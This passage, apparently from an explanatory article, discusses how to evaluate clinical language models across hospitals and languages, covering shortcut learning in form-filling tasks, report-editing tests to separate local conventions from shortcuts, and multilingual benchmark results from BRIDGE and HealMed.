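However, most questions have no passage, so the model receives only the question and the possible answers. After training on the test language, it still answered 96% of these questions correctly, and almost 100% in Greek. It must have learned the answer that annotators usually enter when a report does not mention something. This is useful for filling in the form but requires no understanding of the patient's report. Accuracy on questions with a passage is a better measure of understanding, and it was 77.2% when the system had to find the passages itself.

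A tester can edit reports to find out whether a model fails on them because of a local convention or because it relied on a shortcut. If a model fails to find ages in English reports, the tester can add "aged 74" to a few of them, keeping the age consistent with the date of birth. If the model then succeeds, the problem was the missing wording. A tester could also replace the new hospital's abbreviations in orthopaedic notes with the old hospital's. If recall recovers, the model was relying on a valid cue in the form used at the old hospital. If recall recovers only after the tester adds the old hospital's letterhead, the model was using the letterhead as a shortcut.

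It is better to change the hospital and the language separately where possible. The Pakistani hospital has notes in all three languages, so training on its English notes and testing on its Hindi ones would change the language but not the hospital. Testing the same model on English notes from another hospital would do the reverse. The class frequencies would need to match in both tests.

### How current language models vary by language

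*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 large language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. The best average score was 55.5 out of 100. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Scores in *BRIDGE* varied considerably by language, but each language has its own tasks. English has 35, while French, Norwegian and Portuguese have only three each. A lower average in Norwegian could mean that the models are worse at Norwegian or that those three tasks are hard.

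Adding five examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average rose from 43.8 to 55.5. A model cannot learn much medicine from five examples, so it probably learned the expected format and how the annotators used the labels. A low score without examples may therefore reflect unfamiliar labelling conventions, as may a drop in score at a new hospital.

*HealMed* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it has the same 1,000 items in all nine of its languages. Medical experts corrected the translations. The test covers exam-style questions, the relationship between pairs of statements, and open questions. On the first two types, 14 models lost the following amounts of accuracy on average compared with English:

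| Language | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The averages hide large differences between models. *HealMed* compared accuracy in six languages with plentiful digital text and in three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). For the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only 1.9 to 5.5 points. Among the others, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both had an overall accuracy of about 65%, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. Three models with extra medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so that training did not make up for weakness in a language.

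Accuracy also changed when the experts corrected the machine translations, rising or falling by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These shifts are about as large as the best models' accuracy gaps between languages, so a tester using uncorrected translations could easily mistake a translation problem for a weakness in the model, or the reverse.

Similar scores across languages do not rule out shared shortcuts. Some items in *HealMed* come from MedNLI, where a statement that the patient is well often signals the "contradiction" label. A good translation preserves that cue, so a model that had learned it could use it in Zulu as well as in English, provided it could recognise such statements in Zulu.

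Neither benchmark includes Hindi or Punjabi, so neither gives a direct estimate for the orthopaedic notes. Guessing from a language's general category is also risky, because results differ between Thai and Zulu even though both are in the group with less digital text. The hospital would have to test a current model on its own notes, ideally one it can run locally to protect privacy. Results from the 2023 models in the orthopaedic study are a poor substitute for that test, particularly because the two sets of results disagree so widely.
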